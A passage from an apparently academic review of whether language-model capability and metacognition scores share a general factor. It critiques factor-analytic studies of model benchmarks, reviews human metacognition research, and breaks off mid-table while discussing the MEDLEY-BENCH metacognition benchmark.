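where λⱼ now stands for the test's loading and eⱼ for everything specific to that test. Two tests then correlate at the product of their loadings. If all the correlations are 0.5, each loading is 0.71 and the general factor explains 50% of the variance, against 62.5% for the first component. A percentage from one kind of analysis is therefore not comparable with a percentage from the other.

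To represent the layered view, researchers add group factors, which only some of the tests share. In a bifactor model, each test can have a loading on the general factor and another on its group factor. In the middle column of the first table, these loadings are 0.63 and 0.55. Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in the models' total scores that the general factor explains:

ω_h = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / variance of the total score

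Omega hierarchical falls from 0.80 to 0.48 across the table as the grouping gets stronger. But it also rises with the number of tests, because influences specific to each test average out in the total score. Twelve tests with no grouping would reach 0.84 even if they correlated with each other at only 0.3.

### One factor or three?

The earliest of these studies favoured several abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public set of results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They kept three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text).

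The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so the result doesn't rule out a general factor above them. An average correlation of 0.56 among 27 tasks means that a single component would account for at least 58% of the variance, by the formula for the minimum share. The three-factor model also fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that handles small samples better, found much the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

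Those 29 models were far from independent cases, since OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 had made 21 of them. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11, and the next-highest model scored 1.04. Squaring and adding the published scores shows that these two versions account for more than three quarters of the variance on that factor. The apparently separate reasoning ability may largely reflect how one company's best model differed from the other models at the time.

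Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger panel of 591 models, after removing near-duplicates. In March 2024 they downloaded the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

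They expected four group factors beneath the general one, in line with a standard model of human intelligence. That model failed because it produced negative variances for two of the factors. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model didn't fit well either. They accepted a model with a general factor, one group factor for knowledge and reading combined, and three extra correlations between pairs of similar tests. The general factor in this model explains 66% of the variance, and omega hierarchical is 0.94.

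The data therefore contain a strong general factor, but the structure beneath it is less certain because Ilić and Gignac adjusted their factor model to the same data they used to judge its fit. The high omega also applies more to the total score than to any particular test. On average, a third of a test's variance lies outside the general factor, so two language models with equal totals can differ noticeably on one test.

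Both studies cover models that are now several generations old. The median model in Ilić and Gignac's panel had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and many of the models were variants of the same few open models. Newer analyses of stronger models also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

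Zhu used the same leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, so the two results aren't independent. Of 548 entries, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu selected. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customer requests or completing tasks at a computer terminal, and the other eight cover areas such as science, coding and following instructions. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, because the first eigenvalue (9.53) was above its threshold of 1.79 and the second (0.91) was below its threshold of 1.57.

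Zhu then tested whether a single score was enough to predict a model's results on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Zhu hid the scores for each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted them from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and it appeared on most of the other eight benchmarks too. However, it held only for linear prediction methods. The plain average did better with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse overall.

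The leaderboard scores contain some structure that a single factor doesn't explain, even though parallel analysis didn't detect it. Parallel analysis can miss small factors when one large factor accounts for most of the variance. If a study of metacognition keeps only one factor based on parallel analysis, it has shown that one dimension dominates, but monitoring and control could still be separate abilities.

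### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Across a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive and averaged 0.82.

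To look for structure beneath the general factor, Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlated what was left. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and Krakauer called this pair a reasoning cluster. School arithmetic and coding correlated at 0.53 and formed an execution cluster. Seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer concluded that models involve trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding.

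The method would produce a negative average anyway. Once the first component is removed, a model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on others. If k tests correlate equally, removing the first component leaves every pair with a correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The same arithmetic affects ipsative scoring, in which researchers score each ability relative to the model's own average. Negative correlations between such scores are not evidence that one ability comes at the expense of another.

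The two positive clusters are more informative because they go against this tendency. They also make sense, since mathematics and graduate science were the hardest tests in the set. But the second component explained only about 7% of the variance, and parallel analysis could not have retained it. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, which left at most 0.50 for the second, below the threshold of 1.48.

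Krakauer's title refers to a fall over time in the share of variance explained by the first component. On the five core benchmarks, that share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers pursuing different designs and specialising their models in coding or lengthy reasoning. For four models released later, the share was 64% on a set of four benchmarks.

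This is weak evidence of a decline. Shares of 92% and 77% correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71, and for a single pair of tests, seven models per period are too few to tell those values apart. Averaging over ten pairs helps only partly, because all ten use the same seven models. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, models have less room to differ, which can lower correlations even if the underlying abilities haven't changed. The figure for the last four models is even less informative, because random data can produce a first component of 64% with seven models and four benchmarks, and that share would be higher with only four models.

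When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release and kept the earlier ones, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks peaked at 95.5% and ended at 93.3%. Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark set shifted the first component's weights by only 6.4 degrees, and removing it alone from the full set shifts them by almost as much. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 in July 2026 also gives no sign that the general factor has since split, although Zhu used different benchmarks and a different panel of models.

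### What could produce a general factor

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern in scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. The studies above establish the pattern. It has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for metacognition.

Scores on different tests may correlate because of a common cause, such as the models' size, training data or age. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, so scores will correlate across a panel of models even if each test draws on a separate skill. In Ilić and Gignac's panel, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues found that size was positively related to all three of their factors, most strongly to comprehension.

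Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size. Factor models from psychology don't account for size because people don't differ in anything comparable. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which then determine the scores. Relative to the number of parameters it used, this model fitted results from a large public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it did so without the dominant factor. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

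Release date has a similar effect. When Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each of the five core benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variance in the main factor's scores. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

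A general factor therefore seems to remain after these corrections. It may still reflect scale, because release date and parameter count are imperfect measures of the data, computing power and engineering that went into a model. Correcting metacognition scores for accuracy has the same weakness.

Overlapping skills are another explanation, and they require no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent skills. Suppose there are a thousand such skills and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their skills and correlate at about 0.5. With four such tests, the first component accounts for about 62.5% of the variance, as in the earlier example, although nothing in the model corresponds to g.

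Metacognition tests could easily overlap in the skills they require. To withdraw a wrong answer or state a sensible confidence level, a model has to understand the question, follow the instructions and use the answer format correctly. Scores on two tests that require these skills will correlate even if only one of the tests depends on monitoring. A training method that improved only one of the shared skills would raise both scores, which could look like a gain in general metacognition.

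Test design can increase or even create the correlation between tests. Three of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests drew questions from the same elementary mathematics collection, and two history tests correlated at 0.97. None of the twelve tested spatial ability or short-term memory. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrowness may have inflated the general factor, but note that even the verbal parts of human intelligence tests correlate less strongly with one another than the twelve tests do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the single factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and proposes broadening the range with more basic cognitive tasks.

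Conversely, a separate factor may not reflect a separate ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) place models on a single scale of capability. They report that a model's position on this scale predicts its benchmark scores well but can't describe the model fully. As an example, they cite an analysis by Burnham in which the second component was what they call "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is typical of Anthropic's Claude models. That component reflects one developer's training choices, and it might not have appeared if the analysis had included no Claude models.

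Researchers can test some of these possibilities by specifying a statistical model for each and comparing their fit. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme models at the level of individual questions. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability that is uncorrelated with the others. In the other, a single factor explains everything the questions have in common. The positive correlations found so far are strong evidence against the first model, but they don't identify the cause of a general factor, because a common cause and overlapping skills can produce the same correlation matrix. To identify the cause, researchers need to change something in a language model and see which scores change.

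In Burnell and colleagues' panel, models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (correlation 0.44) but lower on language modelling (correlation −0.50). If instruction training caused both differences, reasoning and language modelling can't be a single ability. But these were different models from different companies, so other differences could be responsible.

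### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence" because high scores may instead reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and skills that a model acquired from its training data. Psychologists measure human intelligence with problems that are new to the person taking the test. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, so it is hard to know whether any question is new to it.

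Ilić and Gignac illustrate the difference with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman replied that IBM had built Watson for that quiz and that it would probably fail a reasoning test. He proposed giving such systems a set of intelligence tests that experts would write specially for them. In the harder version of his challenge, the designers couldn't add data or algorithms after seeing the tests. Ilić and Gignac suggest that current models partly meet this standard, because developers know that they shouldn't train on benchmark questions. But they point out that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and leave the question open.

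A general factor doesn't show whether models are reasoning or recalling. If developers train on similar collections of text, models that have absorbed more of it will do better on every test, so their scores will correlate in either case. The same doubt applies to metacognition, because a model can seem to detect its own errors when it has only learned which kinds of question tend to cause them, and that might not help in a new domain. Ilić and Gignac's tests didn't cover self-evaluation, so their results don't show whether metacognition belongs to the general factor.

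### What a panel of models can show

Four properties of the panel and the tests affect every correlation between models' scores. They matter more for metacognition than for capability because the metacognition panels are smaller and the scores are noisier.

The models in a panel are rarely independent. Members of one family share training data, methods and sometimes the model they started from, so their scores resemble one another. Suppose a panel has n models in families of m, and that the scores on tests x and y correlate within families at ρₓ and ρᵧ. If the two tests are in truth unrelated, the chance variation in their correlation is about what one would get from a smaller number of independent models:

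effective n ≈ n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρₓ · ρᵧ]

If 20 models come from five families of four, and scores within families correlate at 0.8 on both tests, the effective number of independent models is about 7. Removing near-copies helps, but the right rule for identifying them isn't obvious. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, mainly by comparing scores and then names, and found similar results with less strict rules. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, 89 remained, and the main factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

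The strength of a general factor also depends on the range of models tested. Suppose four tests correlate at 0.5 because each has a loading of 0.71 on general ability. In a panel with twice the spread in general ability, from tiny models to the frontier, the correlations rise to 0.8 and the first component explains 85% of the variance. In a panel of frontier models with half the original spread, the correlations fall to 0.2 and the first component explains only 40%. The tests and their relation to general ability are the same in all three panels.

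A common version of this problem is a panel with two tiers of models. In a larger set of 409 leaderboard entries, Zhu found an older, weaker group of 302 and a newer, stronger group of 107. If two groups of equal size differ by two standard deviations on each of two tests, the tests will correlate at 0.5 across the whole panel, even if they are unrelated within each group. Researchers who find one metacognitive factor in a mixed panel therefore need to check whether it persists among models of similar strength. Krakauer did find a significant first component among models released within a few months of each other, but each period had only seven models, and they differed widely in strength.

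Small panels also miss real correlations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

models, where arctanh is a function that gives correlations a roughly normal spread. For r = 0.3, the answer is 85. Most of the panels used to study metacognition have between 8 and 35 models. With 35 models, a study can reliably detect correlations of about 0.46 or more. With 20 the limit is 0.59, and with 8 it is 0.85. These figures assume that the models are independent, so the real limits are higher.

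A correlation that isn't statistically significant is poor evidence that two abilities are separate. If a study of 20 models finds a correlation of 0.3 between monitoring and control, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.66, so the abilities could be unrelated or fairly closely linked.

Unreliable scores make true correlations look smaller. Reliability is the share of variance in a score that reflects real differences between models and would appear again on a repeat of the test. If errors on the two tests are independent, then

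observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The high reliability of the tests is one reason the capability factor is so strong. The median reliability of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests was 0.97, and half of them had hundreds or thousands of questions. Among the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. Reliability also depends on the panel of models. A test with a reliability of 0.90 in a broad panel has a reliability of only 0.60 in a panel with half the spread of scores, because the same amount of error makes up more of the variance.

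Metacognition scores are likely to be much less reliable. Many of them depend on a model's wrong answers, and strong models give few. Cacioli's six-task battery averages 87 questions per task, so a model that answers 95% correctly makes only about four errors per task from which to estimate how often it withdraws wrong answers. Scores that subtract one rate from another are less reliable still. If the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers each have a reliability of 0.8, have the same variance, and correlate at 0.6, their difference has a reliability of 0.5.

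The formula does not hold if the errors are correlated. Scores computed from the same answers share some of their random error, which can push the observed correlation above the true one. Researchers can avoid this by using different questions for each score, or by splitting the questions in half and computing one score from each half.

Together, these limits can hide a strong relationship. Suppose that monitoring and control truly correlate at 0.8, and that a benchmark measures them on separate questions with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The expected correlation between the scores is then only 0.47. In a study of 20 independent models, the observed correlation would fail to reach significance about 44% of the time, and researchers might conclude that two closely related abilities were separate.

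## What factor studies of human metacognition found

Psychologists had to deal with noisy scores and small samples before anyone tested language models for metacognition. They wanted to know whether people whose confidence separates right from wrong answers on a visual task can do the same on a memory task. Most early studies found no significant correlation, and researchers concluded that each domain has its own metacognition. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) review this work in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* and note that the samples ranged from 23 to 52 people. Even 52 people are too few to reliably detect a correlation below about 0.38. Larger studies have mostly found positive correlations between tasks, but the size of the correlations depends heavily on how researchers estimate them.

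### Correlations across tasks

Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 young adults in Grenoble on four tasks. Participants remembered pairs of words, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and added up the numbers in a short string while keeping track of its letters. Each task had only 40 questions, each with two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after each choice.

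The study correlated people's M-ratios (their sensitivity relative to what their accuracy would allow) across tasks in two ways. The simpler method calculates each person's M-ratio on each task, then correlates the results. The other uses a hierarchical model to estimate everyone's M-ratios and the correlations between tasks together. Because the model accounts for the uncertainty in a score from 40 questions, it estimates how the underlying abilities correlate rather than how the noisy scores do.

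| Pair of tasks | Average confidence | M-ratio, calculated separately | M-ratio, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Word pairs and letter-number strings | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Dots and letter-number strings | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| General knowledge and letter-number strings | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
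| Average | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Every correlation is positive. Five of the six M-ratio correlations are clearly above zero in the hierarchical model, but only two are significant when calculated separately. If the correlations averaged 0.48, the first component would explain at least 61% of the variance. An average of 0.15 would guarantee only 36%. For comparison, the first component would explain 25% if the four tests were unrelated. The same data can therefore support either a strong general factor or a weak one, depending on how the correlations are estimated.

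Simulations give some reason to prefer the hierarchical figures. With 40 questions per task, the hierarchical model came closer to the true correlations than the other method did, and with 400 the two did about equally well. But Mazancieux and colleagues generated the simulated data from the hierarchical model's own estimates, so the simulations show only that the method works if the model describes people correctly. The team had also planned to use the ROC area but changed to the M-ratio after collecting the data, because accuracy differed between tasks. With 181 people, the estimates are also imprecise, and the correlation of 0.69 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.94.

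A preregistered study, in which researchers commit to their analysis beforehand, has since found a similar result. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) tested visual perception, memory for recent events, and knowledge of nutrition and of the world economy. Metacognitive efficiency correlated across domains even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, and they estimated the shared variance at up to 15–20%. If that figure is a squared correlation, as it usually is, the correlations reach about 0.39 to 0.45. A factor that makes two tests correlate at 0.45 explains 45% of the variance in each if both tests measure it equally well, so the shared variance is not as small as it looks beside the percentages from factor analysis.

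Lund and colleagues found the lowest correlation between nutrition and economics, which surprised them because they had matched those two tasks on difficulty and surface features. They suggest that people may hold different prior beliefs about how much they know in each field. Similarity between two quizzes was a poor guide to whether self-knowledge on one would correlate with self-knowledge on the other.

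### One factor, or one for each kind of task

Other evidence suggests that metacognition about perception is separate from metacognition about memory. A meta-analysis by Rouault and colleagues (2018), which Mazancieux and colleagues discuss, found that people's metacognitive ability had an average correlation of 0.55 between different perceptual tasks but only 0.09 between perceptual and memory tasks. Lehmann, Hagen and Ettinger, in *Unity and Diversity of Metacognition*, used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well each of several proposed structures reproduces the correlations. They found one factor for metacognition about memory and another, unrelated factor for perception.

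*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* applied the same method to ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with 253 to 547 adults. It found weak generality across all tasks, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. This layered view is consistent with both the high correlations among perceptual tasks and the lower ones between domains.

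Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the format of the tasks. Many early studies compared a visual task with two options on screen to a memory task in which people said whether a single word was old or new. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* argues that people may judge the accuracy of their "no" answers less well than that of their "yes" answers, which can hide a correlation between domains. Mazancieux and colleagues gave all four of their tasks two options for that reason. But identical formats can also inflate a correlation. Their participants used the same confidence scale on every task, so anyone who used it carelessly would have had poor sensitivity on all of them.

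Even a real common factor may not reflect insight into one's own errors. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the dot and general-knowledge tasks were the most closely linked because people can easily tell how hard those questions are. They can see when two groups of dots are nearly equal, and they broadly agree on which facts are obscure. Word pairs offer fewer such cues. The common ability might then be skill at judging difficulty. Moran and Whiting raise a similar doubt about language models.

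### Whether the common part is intelligence

The human data give little support to the idea that metacognition is just general ability. *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* analysed M-ratios together with tests of reasoning, short-term memory, planning and attention. The M-ratio formed its own factor, and over 99% of its variance was unique to it. This alone isn't strong evidence, because random error also counts as unique variance, so an M-ratio that was mostly noise would give the same result.

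*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* largely answers that objection. Its measure of metacognitive ability correlated at 0.37 between a memory task and a task in which people had to notice that the better choice had changed, which wouldn't happen if the measure were pure noise. Yet the measure was almost unrelated to accuracy on either task, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.06. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011) found a strong correlation in metacognitive ability across two visual tasks but none in performance. In the Grenoble study, too, accuracy on the dots task was unrelated to accuracy on general knowledge, although the M-ratios for these two tasks had the highest correlation of any pair.

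Some evidence suggests a common ability even in decisions with no right or wrong answer. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* estimated how uncertain people were about the reliability of their own decisions, both in choices between immediate and delayed rewards and in choices about lotteries. The two estimates correlated at 0.58, although the choices themselves were largely unrelated.

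### Confidence level and sensitivity

People differ in their average level of confidence. This level is separate from sensitivity and is usually more consistent across tasks. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* reports results from 473 people on two tasks. Overall confidence correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, task sensitivity (d′) at 0.26 and the M-ratio at only 0.09. The paper describes the confidence level as trait-like, but notes that it is probably easier to measure precisely, which could account for some of the difference.

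The Grenoble data show that this warning matters. With separately calculated M-ratios, average confidence was twice as consistent as metacognitive efficiency (0.31 against 0.15). With the hierarchical model, efficiency was the more consistent of the two, at 0.48. If the hierarchical figures are right, only about a third of the variance in the separate M-ratios reflected real differences between people. It is therefore well established that average confidence gives more consistent scores than separately calculated M-ratios, but less clear that it is the more stable trait.

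Among people with similar accuracy, calibration scores on two hard tests will correlate simply because the more confident people are overconfident on both. A calibration factor could therefore come from how people habitually use the confidence scale, even if no one monitored their answers.

Experience seems to correct people's beliefs about their own abilities one domain at a time. Hoogervorst, Banellis and Allen (2025), in *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, asked people about their abilities before and after tests in several domains. People who were confident in one domain had a strong tendency to be confident in the others. After the tests, they thought less of their abilities, and they revised their belief about each domain according to how they had done in it.

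### Monitoring and control in schoolchildren

These studies measured only monitoring. van Loon, Orth and Roebers (2024), in *The structure of metacognition in middle childhood*, also measured control, and found that measures of the two grouped together. They tested 325 Swiss pupils, 151 in second grade and 174 in fourth grade. The children learned the meanings of Japanese characters, read short texts, and memorised a code that replaced letters with symbols. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a picture of a thermometer with seven levels. At the end of each task they could withdraw answers, knowing that each right answer they kept would earn one point and each wrong one would lose them three.

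Van Loon and colleagues measured monitoring as the difference between a child's average confidence in right answers and in wrong answers, and control as the share of wrong answers the child withdrew. They compared four factor models. The first had separate factors for monitoring, control and performance, but did not allow for extra correlation between scores from the same task, and it fitted poorly. The other three allowed for that correlation and fitted well. Of these, the model with a single factor for everything fitted significantly worse than the model with one factor for both monitoring and control and another for performance. Van Loon and colleagues preferred this two-factor model and concluded that metacognition for memory is one ability, related to performance but distinct from it.

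The result shows that monitoring and control need not form separate factors just because psychologists can define them separately. It is weaker evidence that they are the same thing, because a model with separate factors for monitoring, control and performance fitted about equally well with the same allowance for shared tasks (p = 0.27 for the difference). The two-factor model scored 1.36 points better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, a margin that statisticians usually regard as negligible.

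The correlations behind the models, averaged here over tasks, also show how much depended on the task.

| Pair of scores | Second grade | Fourth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control in the same task | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Monitoring in two different tasks | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Control in two different tasks | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Monitoring in one task, control in another | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Within a task, children who doubted their wrong answers tended to withdraw them. Across tasks, monitoring scores were nearly unrelated, and control scores were only somewhat more consistent. Much of the link between monitoring and control is therefore specific to each task. Some of it may be an artefact, because both scores depend on the same wrong answers, and children made on average only about two to six errors per task. Van Loon and colleagues also acknowledge that the single factor may partly reflect the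 shared procedure and the verbal nature of all three tasks.

Other studies have found impairments in monitoring or control alone. Van Loon and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and Tullis (2021) in which dividing adults' attention impaired their control but not the accuracy of their monitoring. They also cite Grainger and colleagues (2016), who found that autistic children monitored less accurately than other children but controlled their answers about as well. Both findings are compatible with the two abilities being strongly correlated in ordinary conditions.

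### Loss in one domain after brain damage

Studies of people with brain damage can show whether a person can lose metacognition in one domain and keep it in another. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven with damage to the temporal lobe, and nineteen healthy people. Each person made 200 judgements about which circle held more dots and 200 about which of two words had been on a list, and rated their confidence each time.

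| Average M-ratio | Prefrontal patients | Temporal lobe patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Word memory | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients had about half the normal metacognitive efficiency on the dots task and normal efficiency on the memory task. Their accuracy and average confidence were similar to those of the other groups on both tasks. The damage therefore seems to have reduced their metacognitive sensitivity in one domain without changing how well they saw the dots or how confident they generally felt.

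The finding is tentative because it comes from seven patients whose lesions differed in size and position. Fleming and colleagues point out that the patients might have lost part of a single, shared ability, which would affect judgements of perception more if those judgements demand more of it. That is plausible, since the Grenoble students also had their lowest M-ratios on the dots task. To rule it out, researchers would need to find a double dissociation, with other patients who lose metacognition for memory but keep it for perception. The patients also had at least six months to recover before testing, so an early problem with memory judgements could have disappeared.

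Correlations in healthy people are also compatible with separate mechanisms. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, notes that metacognitive abilities can correlate even when they are associated with different brain structures. If the brain regions that support metacognition in two domains tend to develop together, people with good metacognition in one domain will often have it in the other, and a factor analysis will find a common factor even though no single mechanism produces it.

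### What carries over to language models

Researchers who test language models face the same measurement problems as psychologists, but they can reduce the noise in each score more easily, because a model can answer thousands of questions while a person tires after a few hundred. They are more limited by the number of models. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a guideline that correlations are seldom stable in samples of fewer than 150, and studies of metacognition in models have used far smaller samples. A hierarchical analysis can account for having few answers from each model, but it can't make up for having too few models.

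Studies of language models also need to analyse confidence level separately from sensitivity. Van Loon and colleagues' counterexample applies to models too, at least as a point of logic. The boundary between perception and memory is a less useful guide, because in people it may follow the layout of the brain, and a text-only model has no obvious reason to divide its self-knowledge in the same place. The weak link between nutrition and economics is a better warning for tests of transfer in models, because both tasks were quizzes about facts.

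The meaning of a correlation across the sample carries over least from people to language models. The students in Grenoble grew up separately, each with their own genes, schooling and habits, so a correlation between two of their abilities rests on nearly 181 independent cases. Models from the same developer are not independent. If one company trains its models both to state doubt and to withdraw doubtful answers, those two abilities will correlate across the panel even if they have nothing else in common. van Loon and colleagues could check that their factor structure held in each of two age groups, with more than 150 children in each. The equivalent check for language models would repeat the analysis within each developer's family of models, but those families are far too small in panels of 8 to 35 models.

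## Factor analysis of metacognition scores across models

Van Loon and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of a common ability in their pupils from the effect of using a common procedure in their tests. This problem is more severe in the main factor analysis of metacognition scores across language models, which comes from MEDLEY-BENCH. Abtahi and colleagues tested 35 models from 12 families between 29 March and 3 April 2026, and found one dominant factor in the ratings that other language models gave them. The scores that a program calculated from the models' stated confidence are only weakly related to those ratings and to one another.

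### How the benchmark works

Each of the 130 items presents a problem in medical diagnosis, system troubleshooting, code review, software architecture or statistics, with five claims to assess. The model rates its confidence in each claim first alone, then after a self-review checklist, and finally after reading eight other models' anonymous analyses and a summary of the majority view on each claim. It uses a five-level scale, and a program converts the ratings to values from 0.1 to 0.9. The checklist has questions about which claim the model is least sure of, what the best argument is against its most confident claim, and whether it has contradicted itself. At the last step, the model starts again from its original analysis.

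In a trial on five models, the checklist raised the average share of claims revised from 37% to 96%. A model that revises nearly every claim when told to reconsider is not singling out its low-confidence claims, although the size of each revision may still be informative.

Abtahi and colleagues turn the results into three scores, which they call tiers.

| Tier | What earns a high score | Who scores it |
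|---|---|---|
| Reflective updating | Changing confidence most on the claims where the other analysts disagree most | A program |
| Social robustness | Moving towards the majority when it is right, resisting it when it is wrong, and not giving every claim the same confidence | A program (85%) and judges (15%) |
| Articulation | Restating opposing views fairly, crediting specific arguments, admitting errors | Mostly judges |

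Much of the "social robustness" tier rewards yielding, although its name suggests resistance. Its most heavily weighted measure compares the model's confidence before and after it sees the other analyses. When the majority is wrong, a model scores 1.0 for moving away from it, 0.75 for staying put and 0.1 for moving towards it. When the majority is right and the pressure is at its highest, moving towards it scores 1.0 and staying put scores 0.3. With these scores, a model that always yields outscores one that never changes its confidence if the majority is right on at least half of the claims. In the 100 ambiguous items, a panel of three models confirmed the majority's view on 87% of claims.

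The judges also separately rate each model's text on ten dimensions, such as intellectual courage and transparency. Each rating is the median from three judges, none of them from the tested model's own family. Abtahi and colleagues average these ratings into scores for four abilities: monitoring, control, evaluation (assessing the quality of reasoning) and self-regulation (managing the reasoning process). They attribute the four abilities to Google DeepMind's framework, although that framework divides metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control.

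### The dominant factor

Across the 35 models, the first component explained 80% of the variance in the ten judged dimensions, far more than chance would produce even in a panel of this size. Rank correlations between the four abilities ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, so a model that the judges rated highly on one ability nearly always did well on the others.

When Abtahi and colleagues analysed the ratings item by item instead of averaging them for each model, the variance explained by the first component fell to 63%, and the next two components explained 11% and 8%. Dimensions of the same ability correlated at 0.62 on average and dimensions of different abilities at 0.48, which gives some support to the grouping. But two dimensions of control, yielding gracefully and holding a position with courage, correlated at only 0.37, which is below the average for dimensions of different abilities.

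Abtahi and colleagues also moved one dimension at a time from one ability to another and found that the models' ranking hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.997). They take this as support for their four abilities, but one factor is so dominant that almost any grouping of the ten dimensions would rank the models the same way.

The factor is called "general articulation". It doesn't seem to measure capability alone, because Gemma-3 27B, a small open model, has the second-highest average across the four abilities, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most items have no right answer, so nobody can test whether the factor is separate from capability by holding accuracy constant.

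### Whether control grows with size

The paper's title claims that scale improves evaluation but not control. That would be surprising, given how closely the scores are correlated, and the paper's leaderboard contradicts it. Evaluation rises from 46.3 for GPT-4.1 Nano to 67.5 for GPT-5.4. Control rises almost as much, from 62.1 for GPT-4.1 Nano to 67.1 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 72.8 for GPT-4.1 and 82.3 for GPT-5.4.

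In the leaderboard, control scores in the Gemma family rise from 9.8 in the smallest model to 39.6, 76.0 and 80.1, then drop to 69.7 in the newer Gemma-4, although the caption to the main figure describes control in this family as flat. Evaluation scores follow the same pattern, including the drop. Other pairs of related models show similar results.

| From | To | Change in evaluation | Change in control |
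|---|---|---|---|
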